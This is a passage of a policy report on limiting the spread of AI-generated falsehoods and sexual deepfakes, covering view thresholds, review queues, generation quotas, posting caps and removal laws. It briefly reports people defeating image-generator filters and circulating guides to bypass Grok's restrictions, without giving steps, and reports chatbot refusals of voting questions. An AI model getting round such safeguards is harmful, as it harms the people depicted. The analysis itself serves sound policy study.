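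The accounts that posted AI-generated falsehoods had a third fewer followers on average than the others, though they still averaged almost 600,000. For speed limits, their smaller following makes follower counts a worse guide to where misleading posts will start. These accounts also averaged only 1.4 flagged posts each, compared with 2.4 for the others, so a rule that bans accounts after three misleading posts, like the one in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' simulation, would rarely apply to them.

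The data end in January 2025, before the Grok images and much of today's AI video. Drolsbach and colleagues also did not separate accounts run by people from those run by software.

### Many small posts instead of one large one

AI-generated pictures of Swift also circulated on X in 2024 before she endorsed Kamala Harris that September. Users posted some in replies to other people's posts. Most of these replies drew far less attention than the images that had inspired them, often only hundreds of views, according to DFRLab's *Fake it off* (2024). Each such post matters little on its own, but AI makes it easy to produce many slightly different ones.

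In a hypothetical example, two million views could come from one post or from 10,000 posts with 200 views each. The platform holds any post that reaches 100,000 views for review, one viewer in 1,000 reports what they see, and a reviewer needs one minute per post.

| | One post | 10,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Views per post | 2,000,000 | 200 |
| Total views | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Posts that trigger the circuit breaker | 1 | 0 |
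| Posts that anyone reports | 1 | About 1,800 |
| Views prevented by deletion at the first report | More than 99.9% | About 9% |
| Time to review every post | 1 minute | 167 hours |

The large post gets its first report after about 1,000 views, when almost its whole audience is still to come. A small post has an 82% chance of never getting a report. Faster review would not fix this weakness in detection. Even if the platform deleted posts the instant someone reported them, more than nine-tenths of the flood's views would still happen.

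Lowering the threshold does not help much either, because it would have to be below 200 views to catch these posts, and the platform would then be holding an enormous number of ordinary ones. The platform could instead add up the views of related posts. If all 10,000 are about the same invented event, their combined total passes 100,000 when only a twentieth of the views have happened. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used search terms to group tweets into stories in a similar way, with the same drawback that posts debunking the story match too. Adding up views by account is simpler but easier to defeat, since spreading the posts across 100 accounts leaves each with only 20,000 views.

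Two million views spread across many fakes may also come from fewer people than two million views of one post. If the same followers each see 50 of the fakes, the fakes reach only 40,000 people. Seeing 50 versions of a claim may or may not be more persuasive than seeing one.

#### Copies that are not copies

Matching against known files relies on people re-uploading the same file. A generator can make a new picture from the same prompt every time, with a different pose, background or crop. These pictures share a subject but no common original, so their fingerprints have no reason to match. In the Swift case of January 2024, two dozen stored fingerprints would have covered most of what spread. But in the Grok case, each request produced a new image, so a fingerprint of one would not have stopped the next.

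Classifiers can still recognise nudity in a new image, but they are much less useful against a flood of fake bridges or fake politicians.

#### Floods and review queues

A flood of posts can also delay the review of everything else. Suppose a team can review 1,000 posts an hour and normally receives 900. Someone adds 10,000 posts over one day, or about 417 an hour. The queue grows by 317 posts an hour and reaches 7,600 by the end of the day, when a new post has to wait 7.6 hours for review. After the flood ends, the team can spare only 100 reviews an hour for the backlog, so clearing it takes another 76 hours and the disruption lasts more than four days in total.

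The Facebook posts that Edelson and colleagues measured had a half-life of three hours. If engagement with a harmful post decays exponentially at that rate, removing it 7.6 hours later cuts the share of engagement prevented to about a sixth. The loss is smaller if engagement has a long tail, or if the review queue puts fast-spreading posts first, as Meta's does. With such a queue, the flood mostly delays reviews of other posts with small audiences. That delay may be acceptable for rumours but not for an intimate image of a private person.

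### Limits on the tool

A limit in the AI generation tool takes effect before there is any post to detect. It can cap how much each user generates, restrict who can generate content, or block certain kinds of output.

Quotas limit how many images a few people can make. Under the Google limits described in the first section, making 10,000 images in a day would take 500 free accounts, but only ten subscribers to the most expensive plan. Quotas would have made little difference in the Swift case, because two dozen images are roughly one free account's daily allowance. They might have slowed the earlier search for wording that got past the filter, since this takes many attempts, but only if the company counted refused requests as well as finished images.

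Whether a daily limit per user would have contained the Grok images depends on how many people used the feature. If 1,000 users made all 4.6 million images, a limit of 20 a day would have prevented 95% of them, but if 500,000 users made about nine each, it would have prevented almost none. The published estimates do not include the number of users.

xAI restricted access instead. From 9 January 2026, Grok answered requests on X with a message that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers", as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune. The only comparison of the days before and after is a vague one. A news report carried by LexisNexis described a "noticeable decline" in explicit deepfakes but gave no count, and noted that the number of Grok subscribers was not public. It is also unclear how much of the decline came from the paywall, since worldwide condemnation may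 have discouraged some users by then.

Refuge, a British charity that supports victims of domestic abuse, accepted that the paywall might slightly reduce the volume of abuse and make users easier to trace. It objected that the abuse continued behind the paywall, that X profited from it, and that being able to trace users helps little when so few cases of intimate image abuse end in a conviction. Refuge also said that the change came far too late. By the CCDH's estimate, each day without a restriction added an average of 273,000 sexualised images, too many for a later deletion campaign to track down easily.

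Five days after the paywall, X restricted how all users could edit photographs of real people with Grok. This type of limit is better targeted than a paywall because it leaves harmless uses alone and applies however many images a user wants. But its effect depends on how well the filter works. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. Comparing those dozens with the CCDH's figure of three million does not measure the decline, because Wired's journalists were looking for examples and the CCDH was estimating a total.

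Graphika's account of 4chan suggests why filters let some images through. People in the competitions enjoyed defeating safeguards and treated each new restriction as another obstacle. Microsoft said it had strengthened its systems after the Swift images spread, but requests for more continued. Limits on a company's tool also don't cover image generators that people run on their own computers, where no company can count or refuse requests.

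### Limits on accounts and automated posting

A cap on posting works whatever tool made the material. X allows an unverified account 50 original posts a day, so publishing the 10,000 posts in one day would take 200 accounts. Someone with five accounts would need 40 days to publish all 10,000, at about ten an hour. The review team in the earlier example can handle 100 more an hour, so it would never fall behind. As with slower spread, the benefit of a posting cap depends largely on someone using the extra time.

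Replies are a weak point in posting limits. X allows an unverified account 200 replies a day, so 50 accounts could publish the same 10,000 posts as replies. DFRLab found some of the AI-generated pictures of Swift in replies. The audience of the original account can also see a reply, so the sender doesn't need followers.

Caps per account assume that an account roughly corresponds to a person. That assumption was always shaky, and it is weaker when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can do the tedious work of running two hundred accounts and writing their posts. A cap per verified person or per payment card would be harder to get around, but people would have to identify themselves to the platform. That is a serious drawback for dissidents or victims of abuse who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

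Grok was an unusually easy automated account for X to limit because X owned it. X did not need to detect a hidden network of bots or work out who ran it. Each day, Grok produced about 420,000 images, while an unverified human user could publish 250 posts and replies. Even a very generous cap on Grok's image replies, one that paused the feature for review when use jumped, would have worked as a circuit breaker on total output. It could have caught a surge in images that would not show up in views per post.

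### Labels as a trigger for slower distribution

If a file carries a record of its AI origin, a platform could slow its spread automatically, without waiting for a report or a fact-check. TikTok already keeps some realistic material out of its For You feed while the origin is unconfirmed, and such a record would let it decide immediately.

Labels tend to be missing from the copies that mislead people. In October 2026, a video of a huge wave engulfing a ship spread on X as though it were real. Lead Stories found that copies labelled as AI-generated had been online since at least March. Two detection tools also judged the video to be AI-generated, and one identified ByteDance's Seedance 2 as the probable source. A rule based on labels would have slowed the labelled copies in March but not the misleading one in October. It would also give people a new reason to remove labels, because unlabelled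 copies would spread faster.

A label is also a poor guide to harm. All the AI-generated posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied had a note calling them misleading, yet the language model rated only about 5% of them as highly harmful and rated 77% as hardly believable. Most AI-generated posts never mislead anyone, so the proportion of harmful ones among all labelled posts must be even lower. Slowing every labelled post would mainly affect jokes, art and advertisements.

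Labels would probably be more useful combined with other signals. A realistic AI-generated video of a burning bridge, posted during a war and gaining views quickly, deserves a hold much more than a labelled cartoon does. The Swift images carried another kind of origin mark, a watermark from a website that published little except fakes of this sort. A platform whose software recognised the watermark would have had good grounds to send the images to a reviewer at upload.

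### When the damage is done

The right place for a limit depends on how a harm happens, and especially on how many people have to see the content first.

| Harm | When the damage occurs | Measures that can still help |
|---|---|---|
| False report of an event | As the audience grows, mostly within hours | Circuit breaker, friction, very fast removal |
| Recurring propaganda | With each new wave of sharing | Matching, removal even after months |
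| Fake intimate image | From the first viewer, and for as long as people can find it | Limits on the tool, removal at any time, removal from search results |
| Scam message | When one recipient acts on it | Limits on the tool and on sending |
| Wrong chatbot answer | When one user relies on it | Correction of the chatbot |

The fake video of the Kerch bridge could do damage only if people saw it, so slowing its spread could have helped. The video of the crying soldier is not tied to a date, so delaying it by a few hours would have achieved little, but removing it in its second year could still stop it from spreading again.

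A fake intimate image can do harm even if the only person who sees it is an employer, a classmate or the person it depicts. A limit triggered by the number of views would come too late to prevent that harm. A large audience makes the harm worse, as it did for Taylor Swift, but most victims are not famous and images of them may never go viral.

Much of this material is also outside the platforms where speed limits could apply. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites that host sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 50 members are "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 are women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. They found manipulated images online for eight members, all women. The association is often looser. For 22 members,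 they found a page that included the member's name and biography or portrait and linked to tools for making such images.

The audit also found that traces remain after removal. For 37 members, search engines still listed pages whose content may have disappeared or never existed, and for 26 they listed pages on domains that had gone offline, for example because the authorities had seized them. People find these pages by searching, so slowing resharing in feeds makes no difference. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop all results for a seized domain automatically. The DuckDuckGo experiment, in which demotion halved clicks to Russian propaganda sites, suggests that changing search results can have a large effect even when the page stays up. Shultz and colleagues also argue that the rules act only after the harm is done, and that regulators should judge success by prevention instead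 of the number of takedowns.

Scams can succeed without a cascade. If someone sends 10,000 AI-written messages and one recipient in 1,000 pays, there are ten victims. Nobody has forwarded the messages, so the reproduction number is zero and friction on sharing has no effect. Halving the number of messages sent halves the number of victims, which makes scams the clearest case for limits on sending. Deleting a message helps only recipients who have not yet acted on it.

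Only the person who asked sees a chatbot's answer. Before the US midterm elections, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, NPR, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. The figures on voting facts come from a nonprofit's test of seven chatbots. The nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good (2026), reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that one answer from Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic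 disputed parts of the findings.

If 100,000 voters each asked one such question and the error rate were the same, 5,900 would get an answer that could mislead them. The real number depends on which chatbots people use. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Reporting posts, holding them when they reach a set view count and discouraging reshares would not catch these errors, because the answers are not posts.

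The nearest equivalent of a speed limit is a chatbot that declines to answer. This avoids misleading voters but also withholds answers that could help them vote, much as some friction blocks true news along with false. In the test by Innovating for the Public Good, 32% of the responses to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

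Correcting the chatbot has one advantage over deleting a post, because a single fix can change every later answer. But it doesn't help people who have already asked, since they have no reason to ask again. Those who were given a registration deadline later than the real one may discover the mistake only when they try to register.

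## Legal removal deadlines and duties to slow spread

Most laws on harmful posts regulate the last stage of removal, the time a platform takes to delete a post after someone alerts the platform to it. The limits range from one hour to a week, but the event that triggers the deadline often matters more than the deadline's length.

| Law | What starts the clock | Time limit | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
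|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) | A complaint to the platform | 24 hours if obviously illegal, otherwise usually 7 days | Posts that break listed criminal laws | No longer in force; replaced in May 2024 |
| EU regulation on terrorist content | A removal order from a national authority | 1 hour | Terrorist content | In force; applies since June 2022 |
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | The platform's knowledge of the content, usually from a notice | None in hours ("expeditiously") | All illegal content | In force; applies in full since February 2024 |
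| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | A valid request from the person shown | 48 hours | Intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones | In force; removal rule enforced since May 2026 |
| India's amended IT Rules | A government or court order | 3 hours | Unlawful content, including AI-generated content | In force since 20 February 2026 |
| India's amended IT Rules | A complaint from the person affected | 2 hours | Nude images and impersonation | In force since 20 February 2026 |

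The NetzDG applied to social networks with more than two million users in Germany, and any user could trigger the removal deadline by reporting content. Truong and colleagues note that critics attacked laws of this kind both for being too strict and for not being strict enough. The DSA replaced the fixed deadlines with vaguer duties. A platform must decide on notices "in a timely manner", and it can become liable for illegal content it knows about unless it acts "expeditiously". A notice gives a platform this knowledge only if a careful platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

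The EU's one-hour rule has the shortest limit in the table but is the hardest to trigger. The hour starts only after a national authority finds the material, assesses it and sends the platform an order, not when a user reports it. Except in emergencies, the authority must also explain the procedure to a platform at least 12 hours before sending its first order.

Under the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), only the person shown in an intimate image, or someone authorised to act for them, can request its removal. The written request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a statement of good-faith belief that the image is not consensual, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to delete the image and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". This works for re-uploads of the same file, as in the Taylor Swift case, but each new image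 from a tool like Grok may need its own request. Platforms had a year to prepare, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the rule on 19 May 2026, according to Techopedia's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Gives Platforms 48 Hours to Remove Deepfakes*. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, mentioned that month that the UK has also legislated for a 48-hour limit on such images.

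India made the sharpest cut to removal deadlines. Onmanorama's *India tightens rules on AI content, orders 3-hour takedown of flagged posts* (2026) reports that platforms now have three hours to comply with a government or court order, down from 36. The government introduced the change together with labelling rules for AI-generated content, but the shorter deadlines apply to all content, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?*.

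The European and American deadlines would probably not apply to the fake video of a station fire from the first section. It is neither terrorist content nor an intimate image, and in many countries a false report of a fire is legal unless it causes further harm. An Indian authority could order the video's removal if it judged it unlawful. The deadlines therefore leave out much of the material for which the first hours matter most.

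### What a deadline can still prevent

Edelson and colleagues found that Facebook posts took a median of three hours to collect half of their engagement and had collected 83.5% after 48 hours. A power-law curve through those two points gives a rough estimate of how much engagement each time limit can prevent. The figures below assume that the platform takes the full time allowed.

| Time limit | Prevented share if someone reports the post at once | Prevented share if the report comes after 24 hours |
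|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 69% | 22% |
| 3 hours | 50% | 21% |
| 24 hours | 22% | 17% |
| 48 hours | 17% | 14% |

If content is reported immediately, cutting the limit from 48 hours to one hour raises the prevented share from 17% to 69%. If it is reported a day after publication, the same cut raises the share only from 14% to 22%, and even deleting the content as soon as it is reported would not do noticeably better. This dependence on early reporting is the main weakness of every deadline that starts with a notice or an order. If engagement decayed exponentially instead, every figure in the right-hand column would be below 1%.

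Removal at 48 hours prevents a larger share of engagement when material has a longer life. By Graffius's estimate, YouTube videos have a half-life of 10.6 days, so under exponential decay about 88% of their engagement would come after the first 48 hours. The 48-hour limit also suits fake intimate images better than it would suit false news, because the images do harm for as long as people can find them. But the 48 hours can't start until the victim discovers the image. On TikTok, the mean removal delay for such images was six days in 2024, three times the US limit, although some of that time may have passed before anyone complained.

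A law can shorten the time material goes undetected only by making platforms search for it. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2025), which the regulator updated with its final decisions in November 2026, recommends that certain platforms match uploads against known terrorist content and use software that can detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images. India's rules require platforms to proactively detect unlawful AI-generated content, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. Platforms must also ask users whether an upload is AI-generated and check the answer by technical means.

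However, searching means scanning lawful posts as well as unlawful ones, and the DSA forbids EU governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post.

### Hurried decisions and the Loi Avia

Concern that fast removal leads to wrongful deletions helped to defeat France's Loi Avia. The law would have given platforms 24 hours from a report to remove obviously illegal hate speech and some sexual content, and one hour from an official request to remove terrorist material and child sexual abuse images. On 18 June 2020, the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, struck down both deadlines as disproportionate restrictions on free expression. Truong and colleagues list the law alongside the German and Austrian ones, but its deadlines never took effect.

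The Council objected that the 24-hour rule would have made platforms decide without a judge whether a post was illegal, sometimes on technical legal points that depended on context, and possibly for a large number of reports at once. Each failure, even the first, could have led to a fine of €250,000. The Council concluded that platforms would have had an incentive to delete whatever users reported, whether or not it was obviously illegal. It objected to the one-hour rule because the authorities alone would have decided what was illegal, and an hour was too short for a platform to get a court ruling before it had to comply.

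Hypothetical figures show how strong that incentive could be. Suppose wrongly deleting a legal post costs a platform €100 in complaints and lost goodwill, while wrongly keeping an illegal one costs €250,000. Deletion is then cheaper whenever the chance that the post is illegal exceeds about one in 2,500. Giving reviewers a week instead of a day would change little unless the extra time let them become almost certain that a post was legal. The size of the fine, and whether it applies to single mistakes or only to repeated failures, may therefore matter as much as the deadline.

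Even after the ruling, the EU adopted a one-hour deadline in 2021, and the following year the Constitutional Council upheld the French law implementing it, which includes a fast appeal to a court. The EU rule also covers only terrorist content and exempts material published for journalism, education, art or research. India's three-hour limit is more open to the French objection when the government, rather than a court, issues the order. Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* raises concerns about due process, free expression and whether platforms can comply in time.

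The TAKE IT DOWN Act creates a milder version of the same imbalance. A platform that misses the deadline risks FTC penalties, but it isn't liable for removing an image in good faith because the image appears unlawful, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Unlike the takedown procedure in US copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted the image no formal way to object and sets no penalty for false requests. Intimate images are at least easier to recognise than hate speech, although a reviewer can't tell from an image whether the person shown consented to its publication.

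There is little evidence on how much legal speech such deadlines cause platforms to remove. Truong and colleagues reproduce figures from the Future of Free Speech, a think tank, on comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube over two weeks in June and July 2023.

| Share of vanished comments that were legal | Facebook | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| France | 92.1% | 87.5% |
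| Sweden | 94.6% | 94.6% |

Germany, where the NetzDG was still in force, had the highest shares, but Sweden had no such deadline and was not far behind. Some people will have deleted their own comments, and platforms also remove legal comments that break their rules. The figures are compatible with the deadline having caused over-removal, but they are far from proof of it.

### Duties that act on spread

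In June 2025, Ofcom proposed something close to a statutory circuit breaker. Under *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025), platforms would not recommend material that showed signs of being illegal "unless and until it has been reviewed". The proposal was meant for crises such as the riots that followed the 2024 murders in Southport, England, and for livestreamed terrorist attacks. Like TikTok's holds on unconfirmed content, the measure would depend on suspicion about the content rather than on how fast it spreads.

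Suppose an illegal post gathers reactions at the same pace as the railway clip. It has 7,000 when someone reports it and 15,000 when the platform deletes it 19 hours later. If half of the reactions in between come through recommendations, a hold that starts with the report prevents about 4,000, not counting any further sharing. The deletion prevents only about 1,000. A hold can therefore prevent more reactions than the later removal, although it doesn't affect the first 7,000.

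The version Ofcom adopted in November 2026 is much narrower, covering only children's recommendation feeds. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), the minister's statement to Parliament, describes it as protecting child users from suspected illegal content while platforms assess it. If children accounted for a tenth of the reactions in the example, the hold would prevent about 400 instead of 4,000. It would also do little about scams aimed at adults, although the consumer group Which? had drawn Ofcom's attention to the role of recommendation systems in spreading fraud.

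The measure is not yet in force. The government laid it before Parliament on 16 November 2026, and either House can object during a 40-day scrutiny period. If neither does, it takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues it, so it cannot apply before mid-January 2027. According to the UK government, platforms that follow all the relevant recommendations will automatically count as compliant, but platforms may use other measures if they can show that these are equally effective.

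Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation that seriously threatens public safety in the UK and is linked to a surge in certain illegal or harmful content, such as terrorism, hate or foreign interference. Platforms at sufficient risk should prepare a written plan and activate it as soon as reasonably practicable once they decide that a crisis is happening or likely. The large ones should also give the police a direct line to them. Each platform uses its own indicators to identify a crisis, so it can respond without waiting for an official declaration. The measures still had to go through Parliament when Ofcom announced them in June 2026.

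The DSA places broader duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, they must assess the systemic risks of their services, including the rapid and wide spread of illegal content, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The DSA lists steps such as changing recommendation systems, redesigning features and speeding up moderation. A forwarding cap or a circuit breaker could count towards compliance, but the DSA does not specifically require either. Platforms carry out the first assessment themselves and can overlook a risk, as X did when it left Grok out of its annual reports.

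In a crisis that seriously threatens public security or public health, the European Commission can require these platforms to take measures for up to three months, and can extend the requirement once by up to three more. It first needs a recommendation from a board of national regulators, and each platform then chooses its own measures. This procedure could help in a war or a pandemic, but a fake video of a station fire would get most of its views before the board could meet.

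None of these duties slows all posts regardless of content. The Social Media NUDGE Act, a 2022 US Senate bill that Congress never passed, came closer. Researchers would have identified content-neutral measures, such as limits on sharing or prompts to read an article before sharing it, and the FTC would have decided which ones large platforms had to adopt. Virginia passed a law in 2025 that limits under-16s to an hour a day on each social media app unless a parent changes the setting, but it doesn't limit how fast posts spread.

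### Speed limits and free expression

The case for content-neutral speed limits is that they delay posts rather than delete them. An author whose legal post is deleted by mistake loses all of its remaining audience. Under a limit that applies to every post, the author can still publish, followers can still find the post, and nobody has to decide whether it is true. US courts also judge content-neutral rules more leniently. A law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. A neutral rule about the time, place or manner of speech has to serve a significant public interest, be narrowly tailored to it and leave people other good ways to communicate.

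This argument supports a cap on forwards or a hold at a fixed number of views. It does not cover Ofcom's hold, which depends on suspected illegality, or the demotion of sources that a platform considers unreliable. Even a neutral limit may restrict the platform's own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated the selection and ordering of posts in feeds such as Facebook's as protected expression, so a law requiring platforms to stop recommending a post at a certain point could be challenged on that ground. A platform could adopt the same limit voluntarily without this problem, because the First Amendment restricts only the government.

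Critics can reply that a delay sometimes has the same effect as a ban. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights called news "a perishable commodity" and warned that even a short delay could take away its value. Better design cannot fully solve this problem, because slowing a post without review reduces its total spread mainly by giving people time to lose interest, and they lose interest in true reports as well as false ones. Suppose someone films police beating a demonstrator at 18:00 and calls for a protest to start at 20:00. If the platform holds the video back for six hours, strangers will see it only after the protest should have taken place.

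*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a US Supreme Court case on film censorship, offers a possible compromise. The Court held that a censor must either license a film within a short, fixed period or go to court to stop it. A circuit breaker on this model would release a post automatically if no reviewer acted in time. However, holds short enough to be acceptable may achieve little unless a reviewer is available to act during them. In Huang's simulation of Bluesky, holds of up to half an hour prevented almost none of the spread of hateful posts.

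People can appeal a demotion only if they know about it. The DSA requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict a post's visibility, including by demotion, and gives users at least six months to complain. These rights apply when the platform acts because a post is illegal or breaks its terms, so they may not cover a hold that depends only on the number of views. Even a successful appeal may do little for a post's author if the platform restores visibility after a week, because Facebook posts collect most of their engagement within two days.

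Whoever sets the threshold also gains power over public debate. A government that could lower it during an election or a strike could slow its opponents' posts without banning them, and a platform's owner could do the same with less scrutiny. Exemptions make the choice more political, because exempting ministries and established news organisations lets their version of events spread at full speed while a bystander's video is slowed. Without any exemptions, emergency warnings are slowed too. A neutral rule can also affect one political side more than the other. Twitter's prompt to quote, which applied to every post, reduced retweets of liberal news outlets far more than those of conservative ones.

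Publishing the threshold and a record of every hold would help outsiders check for favouritism. But spammers would also learn how many views each post can get before the platform intervenes, and AI tools make it easy to produce many posts that stay below that number. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder to evade, but also makes it easier for the platform to abuse. Independent auditors could inspect it in confidence, though determined spammers might still work it out by tracking how many views their own posts get before they stall.
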